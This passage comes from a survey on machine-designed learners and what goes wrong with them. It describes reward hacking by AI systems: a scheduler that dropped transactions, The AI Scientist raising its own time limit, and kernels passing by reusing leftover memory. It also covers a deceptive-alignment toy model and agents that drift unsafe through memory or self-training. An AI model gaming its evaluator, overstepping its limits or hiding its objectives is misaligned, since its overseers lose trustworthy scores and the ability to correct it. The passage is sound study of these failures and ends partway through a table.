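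A badly chosen measure causes problems even if the code is correct and the result carries over to new tasks. In the earlier example with two weights, the loss after one step favoured a step size that was worse after 20 steps. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that language models asked to speed up software sometimes removed features from it. A measure that counts only speed rewards removing features.

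### The scheduler that dropped 99 transactions

One of the tasks that Oved and colleagues used to compare three search methods was to order transactions so that a system finishes them sooner. The score depends on the makespan, the total time the schedule takes:

score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

Each workload contains 100 transactions, but the validity check tested only whether a schedule was a reordering of the transactions it contained, not whether it included all 100. With four transactions, the schedules "3, 1, 4, 2" and "1" would both pass. The best program from AdaEvolve scheduled only one transaction per workload. Its makespan was 46, so it scored 1,000,000 / 47 = 21,277, about four times the best earlier result.

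The table covers three workloads, or 300 transactions.

| Search method | Transactions scheduled by its best program | Makespan | Best score of 40 runs | Average score of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 3 | 46 | 21,277 | 4,766 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 | 4,229 |
| EvoX | 300 | 227 | 4,386 | 4,255 |

The less work a method's programs did, the higher its best score. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs dropped 99 transactions per workload, but they also inflate its average. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last instead of first.

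One AdaEvolve run would have had a 5% chance of including the exploit, and three runs, the most papers usually report, a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues therefore see the discovery as another reason to do more runs. But more runs help only if someone investigates the result. A fourfold jump looks suspicious, while OpenEvolve's 13% lead over EvoX looks like ordinary progress. Yet OpenEvolve's program also left out about 45 transactions.

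Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from each run on new, randomly generated workloads to reduce noise, but this did not expose the flaw because dropping transactions works on any workload. A check that all 100 transactions appear would stop the exploit. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator so that their scores would be comparable with earlier work, and they warn that the leaderboard partly reflects how many transactions a program drops.

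### The AI Scientist and Sakana's GPU kernels

Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. It proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts a paper. Its developers limited each run to two hours. *AI Finds A Way*, which shares authors with the original project, reports that when one experiment reached this limit, the system raised the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, the system added a command that made its script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

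The developers considered these changes easy to spot and fix. Neither change falsified a score directly, but a candidate that doubles its own time limit gets an unfair advantage in a search that compares algorithms on equal budgets.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined evolutionary search with language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a graphics chip. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who had examined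 some of the kernels pointed this out.

Later work explains how this kind of exploit can happen. The evaluator first runs a trusted reference program, whose output stays in the chip's memory. The candidate then requests memory for its output and may get the same block, with the correct answer still in it. If the candidate writes nothing, the evaluator reads the old answer, accepts it as correct and records a very short running time. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common exploits on KernelBench, the lab's benchmark for GPU code.

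### How often it happens

Estimates from 2026 of how often a search exploits its scoring vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) searched for programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. A small language model reviewed every candidate for exploits. It flagged 7.8% of the programs that GPT-5.2-Codex wrote, or 16.6% when GPT-5.2-Codex could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. These rates come from two runs per setting on one task and depend on the reviewing model's judgement.

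Without the reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex's highest score exceeded 10 billion, but no valid packing can score above √(26/π), or about 2.88. The circles' areas can add up to at most 1, so the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. Under that constraint, 26 equal circles have the largest sum of radii, which gives the limit.

Ishibashi and colleagues credit the review with keeping the search on track, but their results don't show that it led to better packings. After they discarded scores above 3, the best score was 2.63599 both with and without review, so a simple ceiling on scores worked just as well on this task.

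*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that the visible score rose without a gain on held-out tests in 73.8% of attempts to improve GPU kernels and 46.8% of attempts to improve other algorithms. The overall rate was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. These rates are much higher than in the Anthropic and Berkeley study of training methods, where the monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. Much of the difference is probably due to the paper's broader definition, which includes overfitting as well as deliberate exploits.

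Researchers also disagree about whether stronger models make the problem worse. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that they do, but tested only two models on this question. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden tests. Both findings could be true, because a stronger model could write more reliable programs and also be better at finding flaws in an evaluator. Most of the gaps in *SpecBench* came from programs whose features worked separately but failed in combination, and deliberate exploits were rare.

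### What the usual remedies catch

Hidden held-out tasks expose memorised answers, such as the stored outputs of the false compiler. To keep these tasks hidden, Goldie and colleagues generate the code for them only after the search has finished. But held-out tasks don't help when the evaluator applies the same faulty check to them, as the scheduling case shows.

Making the visible tests more thorough is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for one database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

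Goldie and colleagues also restore all the fixed files in a codebase before the held-out test. This would undo an edit to a scoring script or to a time limit stored in a fixed file, but it would not stop a program from changing memory while it runs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) addresses that problem by isolating the reference output from the candidate. Its system also inspects code before compiling it, for example to detect attempts to replace the timing functions. The agent's instructions also discourage cheating, but the system does not rely on them to prevent it.

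Independent re-implementation means writing a second evaluator from the task description, without copying the first. A second author would probably require a schedule to include every transaction, and new code would be less likely to leave the correct answer in the same place in memory. However, an independent evaluator that runs the same tasks cannot detect overfitting to them. It also inherits any mistake in the task description.

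Reading the winning program can reveal all these failures if the reader understands the code and the task's purpose. But this takes time, so a search could also reject implausible scores automatically. For example, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports average best scores of just under 0.01 for programs that plan cloud data transfers, so a search on that task might reject anything above, say, 0.015. Such a ceiling is easy to apply, but it misses exploits with believable scores and could reject a real breakthrough.

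Language models can read more programs than people can, but they miss many exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63%. If a search produced ten exploits and the reviewer had an independent 63% chance of catching each, it would catch all ten only 1% of the time. A single missed exploit wins the search if it has the highest score. Asking an agent to criticise its own work is also unreliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism lowered the rate of reward hacking for GPU kernels by about 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it had no consistent benefit on other algorithms and sometimes increased the rate.

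| Remedy | Exploit of the evaluator's code | Overfitting to design tasks | Badly chosen measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden held-out tasks | only if the exploit fails on new tasks | yes | no |
| Restoring fixed files | only edits to those files | no | no |
| Independent evaluator | usually | only with new tasks | only if it uses a better measure |
| Reading the program | often | if the program contains memorised answers | if the reader notices what is missing |
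| Score ceiling | only implausible scores | rarely | no |

### When the product is a learner

A faulty update rule can damage every model that people later train with it. Some exploits would be easy to notice at that point. For example, a rule that relied on answers left in the evaluator's memory would fail as soon as someone used it elsewhere. Flaws that still produce a plausible model are harder to detect.

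Suppose an evaluator lets an update rule skip training examples and averages the loss only over the examples it used. One rule learns from all ten examples and reaches a loss of 0.3 on each. Another skips the hardest example and reaches 0.1 on the other nine, but its loss on the skipped one is 5. The evaluator scores the second rule as better, although that rule's average loss over all ten examples is 0.59. The outer loop therefore selects a rule that ignores hard examples. If a bank used this rule to train a fraud detector, it might skip the rare frauds because they are hard to predict, and a hospital's diagnostic model might miss rare diseases for the same reason. Testing on held-out tasks would not reveal the problem if the same evaluator scored them.

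There is little direct evidence about exploits in generated update rules. The closest evidence comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which an outer loop rewrote an agent that improves other code. Each agent saw only public scores, while the outer loop selected agents by private scores. Srikanth and colleagues then gave the agents an unfamiliar task, speeding up GPU kernels, and checked whether the gains survived when the kernels ran inside a real training program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for a hand-designed agent. With only 38 cases per agent, the difference between the last agent and the hand-designed one amounts to three cases.

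The search changed a behaviour that the outer loop had never scored, and the change carried over to new tasks. In this case it was an improvement, but the score did not guarantee that it would be. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the change.

The final agent also contained a patch for a held-out scoring script that failed on every test case whenever one case failed. The patch repaired the script, but it also shows that a candidate's code could affect its own held-out scoring, even though public and private scores were separate.

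In an evolved program, the fault in the fraud example might be one visible line, such as an instruction to skip any training example with a loss above 2. If the rule were a trained network like DiscoRL's, researchers would have to look for the fault in the models the rule trains, for example by measuring their errors separately on common and rare cases.

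## What objective does a generated learner pursue?

Even a correct evaluator measures only how candidates behave on the design tasks, where very different learners can behave alike. The outer score is the number the outer loop uses to rank candidates. The inner objective, if a learner has one, is the quantity it improves during its inner loop. On new tasks, the learner's behaviour may achieve something different from both.

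In DiscoRL, the outer score and the inner objective differ by design. The outer loop measures the reward agents earn, but each agent mainly reduces the distance between its outputs and the meta-network's targets. Matching those targets earns reward only to the extent that it improves play, so on an unfamiliar game an agent could match them closely and still play badly.

### Two learners with the same score

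Suppose each task has two levers and allows ten pulls. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In every design task, a bell rings whenever a lever gives a reward of 1. Two learners each try both levers once, then one repeats the lever that gave the reward while the other repeats the lever that rang the bell. Both earn 1 from the two trial pulls and 8 from the rest, so no outer loop could rank one above the other.

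In the held-out task, the bell rings only for the lever that doesn't pay.

| Learner | Reward, design tasks | Reward, held-out task | Bells, held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the lever that paid | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Repeats the lever that rang | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Pulls at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bell learner still learns well and finds the bell as quickly as before, which is why it does worse than random play. A learner that had simply failed to transfer would score about 5.

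Tasks in which the bell and the payment don't match would distinguish the two learners, but only if the outer loop includes some during design. If 1% of possible tasks are like this, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. If the sample contains one, the bell learner's average falls only from 9 to 8.92, and noisier tasks could easily hide that difference.

### When would training produce an optimiser?

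The bell learner follows one fixed rule. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss something more capable, a trained network that is itself an optimiser. This means it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its inner objective a mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, although its designer was one.

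A trained update rule optimises because its designers built it to. Hubinger and colleagues set this case aside and asked when a network trained for some other task would learn to optimise because doing so raises its score. They thought networks like RL² were the closest existing examples.

Their main argument compares two ways of using a training budget. They measure search effort in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and the network will meet N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can tune the network for every situation, which spreads the budget over all N. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search itself whenever it meets a situation. Each situation then receives

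(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, if P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search requires 50 bits of training, then f(x) = 50x and x can be at most 20.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation, tuning only | Bits per situation, search only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Internal search outperforms tuning once there are more than 50 kinds of situation. In automated design, researchers vary the design tasks so that a generated learner will transfer, and this variety also favours an optimiser. However, Hubinger and colleagues describe their model as a toy with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Real tasks share features, so one adjustment can help with many of them, and tuning stays competitive over more kinds of situation than the table suggests.

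Other conditions can make a learned optimiser more or less likely. Memory makes a long internal search easier. A preference for short programs also favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of the turns in one large maze. Limits on running time favour ready-made rules instead. Gradient descent may also never reach an optimiser if a partly formed one scores no better than none. Training can miss a better algorithm, as it did with RL² on long bandit problems.

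### Why the inner objective may be a proxy

If training does produce an optimiser, the outer loop still selects it by its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an outer score that counts only the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the data are enough to identify the right objective. But a network that maximises button presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can, so selection by behaviour can't separate them.

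They also suggest that a proxy might have an advantage because it can be quicker to compute. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who cared about avoiding pain could tell at once that stubbing a toe is bad. A proxy can also take less space to represent, and training may reach it earlier because it depends on fewer other parts of the network being in place.

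Pursuing a proxy causes no problem while the proxy and the outer score rise together. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose inner objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. The robot cleans well in training, but once it can scatter the dust again, it gets a higher count by alternately scattering and sweeping than by leaving the floor clean.

### What the deceptive case requires

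In the most serious case that Hubinger and colleagues describe, a network scores well because scoring well protects a different inner objective from correction. They call this deceptive alignment and argue that it requires all of the following:

- The inner objective covers what happens after future changes to the network's parameters.
- The network can model the fact that training selects it by a particular score, and has some model of that score.
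- The network expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

Suppose a network plays five rounds on a grid. The outer score rewards reaching corner A, while the network's inner objective counts visits to corner B over all five rounds. Training can change the network only after round one and after round two. If the network goes to B in either of those rounds, the change makes it go to A from then on. Going to B in the first round therefore yields one visit, while going to A twice and then to B yields three. An optimiser that pursued the inner objective and modelled these rules accurately would go to A in both training rounds and earn a perfect outer score in them.

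RL² does not meet these conditions on its bandit tasks. Its designers cleared its hidden state before each new task, and the rewards it received did not describe the outer loop. By contrast, a language-model agent that rewrites learning code usually has instructions that explain how the evaluator will score it. These make it easy for the agent to model the score, but they don't give it a lasting objective or an expectation that modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say it isn't clear when training would favour an objective that extends across parameter updates.

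### Does a network need an objective at all?

A trained network may contain only a collection of useful rules rather than an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues accept this for many systems, including image classifiers. They also concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimiser, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing a coherent goal.

Behaviour also does not establish which objective a learner pursues. Any system can be described as maximising some objective. Even a bottle cap can be described as maximising the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Such a description is uninformative unless it predicts what the system will do in new conditions. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what counts as having a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the view that a real goal needs an internal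 representation with the practice of attributing goals to a thermostat because doing so helps to predict the room's temperature.

The problem of control remains despite this objection, since the bell learner loses 8 points without comparing any plans. But the objection does change what to expect in unfamiliar conditions. If someone replaced the levers with a keypad, a fixed rule about levers would stop working, while an optimiser with a model of the keypad could search for a new way to ring the bell. Doubts about inner objectives are therefore a better reason to expect clumsy failures than to expect no failures.

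### Outer loops that reveal hidden incentives

An outer loop can also change a learner's behavior without changing the metric. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can influence the data they will receive later. For example, a system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. They call the incentive to drive people away "hidden" if the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it.

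One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward in the current round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. The inner loop counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. Cooperation was the sign of failure because it meant the agent was giving up current reward to improve its later circumstances.

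In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guesses were 0 and 0. But a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other number exactly 0 in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error, and training on that error alone pushes the guess back towards zero.

Learners trained with only the inner loop almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies their learning rates. This outer loop used the same loss or reward as the inner loop. Learners in large populations often failed the tests, and more frequent copying made failure more likely.

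The longer horizon is part of the explanation. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that summed the rewards in each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, probably because an agent that cooperates now tends to have cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. A new defector earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, so steady cooperators often outrank it when the copying takes place.

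This effect can also arise without an outer loop. An ordinary method that learns the value of each action mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Population-based training is also unusually powerful because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings. The outer loops behind DiscoRL and Lion kept only the learning algorithm, so these experiments don't show how strong the effect would be with them. Still, any outer loop that scores performance at the end of a run rewards an algorithm whose early steps made the later data easier.

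Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who were interested in what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Faster learning could explain some of this, so they compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused more change than those without it above 60% accuracy, and less below.

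The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next, so cooperation no longer improves its own rank. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. In the recommender, it had no significant effect on the shift, because the copies of the audience had diverged and each learner kept receiving users whom other learners had changed. A real service also can't make copies of its users, which the method requires.

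### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on proxies used fixed game-playing agents instead of generated learners. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left and earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers moved the coin after training, and the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often without getting the coin. It had learned to move right, a proxy that earned full reward in every training level.

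More varied levels reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This suggests that an outer loop's design tasks need not cover every case. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position, while the designer of a new learning algorithm may not know which regularity has become the proxy.

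Measuring the failure was hard because an agent running right picks up many coins by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected about 59% of the moved coins, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. These results show that skill can transfer to new levels without its target transferring too, but not that the agents searched for anything, since a habit of moving right would be enough to produce the same behavior.

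### Can researchers read an objective inside a network?

If behaviour can't identify an inner objective, an alternative is to look inside the network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, to move to a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

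Fetching the key could be a goal in its own right or a mistake about the route. Arghal and colleagues investigated what the model represented by training probes, small models that predict some fact from a network's activations. In the basic navigation task, the probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly agreed with that map. Such a map could help distinguish a system that has the wrong target from one that has the right target but represents its location incorrectly. However, a probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, so a probe for the goal square would not reveal an objective that nobody had thought of.

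Sen Sharma and colleagues came closer to reading out a goal in words. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, separate units within the model's attention layers, whose output represented the next step. When they inserted this output into a separate run of the model, the model described the coming step correctly in at least 90% of cases, three tokens before it began to write the code. The same output made the model carry out the step in another programming language about 87% of the time. These rates are somewhat generous because the language model that judged the answers also gave credit for partial matches.

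This is strong evidence that the representation influences what the model does. But disabling the 122 heads left most of the model's ability intact, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers disabled 250. Other parts of the network can therefore carry the same information, and a monitor that watched only the main heads might miss it.

The prompts also stated every step. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading its instructions and comparing them with the code it has written so far, instead of carrying a goal forward. No prompt would state an inner objective that an outer loop built into the weights, so the method's success at reading instructed steps is only weak evidence that it would find such an objective.

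Broader assessments of interpretability are also cautious. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successful explanations of networks come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings are still largely unknown. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) concludes that interpretability methods can't yet replace thorough behavioural tests.

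### Which generated learners can people read?

The form of a generated learner determines how much of this work is necessary. In their 2025 comparison for reinforcement learning, Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of trained networks, and of copies distilled from them, as bad. They rated formulas fitted to the networks as medium, because these tend to contain many constants that obscure what they do. They rated code from a language model as good, partly because each proposal came with a plain-text explanation. These ratings are the researchers' subjective judgements, and an explanation can be wrong, as when AutoTTS's comments described a limit that its code did not contain.

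Code can make an inner objective explicit. CG-FPD's planner, for example, weighs both predicted reward and the risk that the episode will end, while the outer score counted only reward. A reader of the code can ask whether the risk term would mislead the agent in a task like MountainCar, where the episode ends when the car succeeds.

The lever example shows how an inspector might look for the bell rule in each form.

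| Form | How to look for the bell rule | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | find the line that chooses a lever and check which stored value it uses | what any model trained by the program has learned |
| Trained update rule | feed it invented records in which bell and payment disagree, and see which action it reinforces | its response to records that nobody tries |
| Trained network | run the same test, then find where the activations store bells and payments, and alter each to see whether the choice changes | a different rule that takes over in other tasks |

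With the update rule and the network, an inspector has to suspect that the bell matters before testing for it. In a short program, an inspector who had never thought of the bell could still see a variable that records it. Such a variable is harder to spot as programs grow and fill with lines that do nothing, as they did in the search that produced Lion. Even when people can read a line, they may not be able to explain why it works, as happened with one step-size rule in AutoML-Zero.

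## What changes when a generated learner keeps learning in use?

A test before release measures a generated learner only as it is at the time. Any change the learner makes to itself after the outer loop has finished is further learning, and it can lead to behaviour that the test didn't cover. How the behaviour changes depends on how the learner learns, what data it receives and how its actions affect those data.

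Suppose a customer-service agent gives a refund in 5% of conversations. It stores every conversation that earns a high rating, and each month it gives refunds as often as they appear among last month's stored conversations. At shop A, customers give a high rating after 90% of refunds and after 60% of other conversations. If p is this month's share of refunds, next month's share is

p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.6(1 − p))

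The odds of a refund, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by half every month. At shop B, customers rate both kinds of conversation equally, so the share stays the same.

| Months in use | Refunds at shop A | Refunds at shop B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 29% | 5% |
| 10 | 75% | 5% |
| 15 | 96% | 5% |

The two agents are identical at release, so no test of their behaviour then could tell them apart. To predict how they would later differ, a tester would need to know the learning rule and how each shop's customers respond to refunds.

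### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides a self-improving language-model agent into four parts that can change. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same division.

| Part | How it changes |
|---|---|
| Weights | the agent trains its language model on tasks it has generated |
| Memory | the agent stores notes on past tasks and adds them to later prompts |
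| Tools | the agent writes or downloads small programs and keeps them for reuse |
| Workflow | the agent rearranges steps such as drafting, reviewing and choosing an answer |

If θₜ stands for all four parts after t tasks, τₜ for the record of what the agent did on the next task and rₜ for the feedback, then

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

A release test measures θ₀. The record τₜ depends on θₜ, so each change also affects the data for the next one.

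Generated learners differ in what they change during use. DiscoRL's rule changes an agent's weights, while the rule's own parameters stay fixed. RL² changes only its activations, which serve as a short-term memory. TabPFN carries nothing over from one table to the next.

Most of the evidence on behavioural drift comes from agents with a human-designed update function f. It shows what can go wrong in general when an agent keeps learning, but only indirectly what a machine-designed f would do.

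### The misevolution study

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for further learning that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction. In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software-repair problems over three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

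The model's weights did not change, so removing the notes would restore its original behaviour. But a comparison with an empty memory cannot show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or any long text about coding would have done the same.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model acted unsafely without the memories, but with them the average rate of unsafe behavior was 71.8%. When a user had been shot, one medical agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers deliberately included tempting shortcuts in the histories, so the rate shows how strongly a bad history can influence an agent, not how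 often such histories arise.

Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. This was one simulation with ten test requests at each check, but it suggests that a single experience can change an agent's behaviour much faster than in the shop example.

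Self-training caused a more gradual decline. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from whether the solutions work. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. The first two columns give the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests.

| Model | Safe answers before | After | Malicious code refused before | After |
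|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| 14B, general | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| 7B, coding | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| 14B, coding | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

Safety declined even when the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A separate agent that taught itself to use a computer completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test tasks after training, up from 39.5%. Before training, though, it had avoided some unsafe actions only because it was unable to complete them. On one phishing site, for example, it got stuck before reaching a dangerous button.

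For tools, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool for unpacking archives, then used it on an archive containing a file path that led outside the chosen folder, where unpacking could overwrite a system file. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks had an unsafe outcome, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Language models already write insecure code without any further learning, but an agent that keeps the code repeats the mistake in later tasks.

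Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often did so for only 7.3% of the 371 samples.

Changing the workflow also reduced refusals, although the new workflow looked harmless. An automated search for better coding performance produced a workflow that writes three answers and then selects from them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The extra attempts may explain the drop. If each attempt refuses independently with probability 0.363 and the last step picks any answer that contains code, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, which has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but Shao and colleagues found that the selection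 step favoured more detailed and more harmful answers.

### Later tests of newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory experiment with 11 newer models. It used the same kind of test cases and again had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers, so it extends the original study more than it independently confirms it. The table averages its results over all 11 models.

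| Scenario | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

In sales, much of the unsafe behaviour was present before the models had any memories. The models also varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any scenario, with or without memory, which shows that drift through memory is avoidable. But it was still vulnerable through its tools, with unsafe outcomes in 40% of the tool-reuse tests, and it adopted 86% of the malicious GitHub projects.

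In one case from the same report, further learning seems to have improved safety. Agents running on the open-source framework OpenClaw spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The attacks hid instructions in web pages to trick the agents into harmful actions, such as giving away passwords or other secrets.

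| Model | Successful attacks, original file | Successful attacks, rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The researchers attribute the improvement to the forum's content, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Agents on a forum full of bad advice might have become less safe. The result also comes from only one rewritten file, and agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left their files unchanged.

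### Can one learned fault spread?

A learner that exploits its feedback may also learn to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it happens to a language model trained on a narrow fault. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* trained four open-weight models on answers containing errors in mathematics, code or medicine, then measured dishonesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally.

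Dishonesty rose in all four models, often as much from subtle errors as from severe ones. Adding just 1% faulty medical answers to an otherwise clean training set raised the dishonesty rate above the original model's by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and 24 points for Seed-OSS-36B. An agent that selects its own training data could easily include that many bad examples, since an answer that exploits the scoring looks like a success.

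These experiments put the faults into the data on purpose. They show how far a fault can spread once a model has learned it, but not how often a model would learn one by exploiting its rewards.

One way to limit the spread is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, such as writing code only to pass the visible tests. The aim is for the model to associate the trick with that request, so that training changes its behaviour less when nobody asks for the trick. Anthropic's 2025 work on the method cites a parallel study by Tan and colleagues, in which inoculation prompting prevented emergent misalignment, and a study by Azarbal and colleagues, in which using it during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking itself.

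A prompt that strongly elicits a behaviour tends to inoculate better against it, but Anthropic found this relationship too noisy for choosing prompts reliably in advance. More passes over the training data sometimes weakened the effect. Someone also has to know which behaviour to name, which may be impossible if a learner discovers a new exploit after release.

### Runs longer than the search allowed for

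An outer loop scores candidates on runs of limited length, so it doesn't select for what happens afterwards. Suppose a learner has to estimate a fixed number from measurements x whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. It updates its estimate θ by

θ ← θ + η(x − θ)

One candidate sets η to 1/t at step t, which makes θ the average of all measurements so far. Another keeps η at 0.1. The outer loop scores both by expected squared error after 100 steps, which is 1/100 for the average and 0.1/(2 − 0.1), or about 0.053, for the constant step.

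| Rule | Squared error after 100 steps | Steps to cover half of a change at step 100 | Steps to cover half of a change at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
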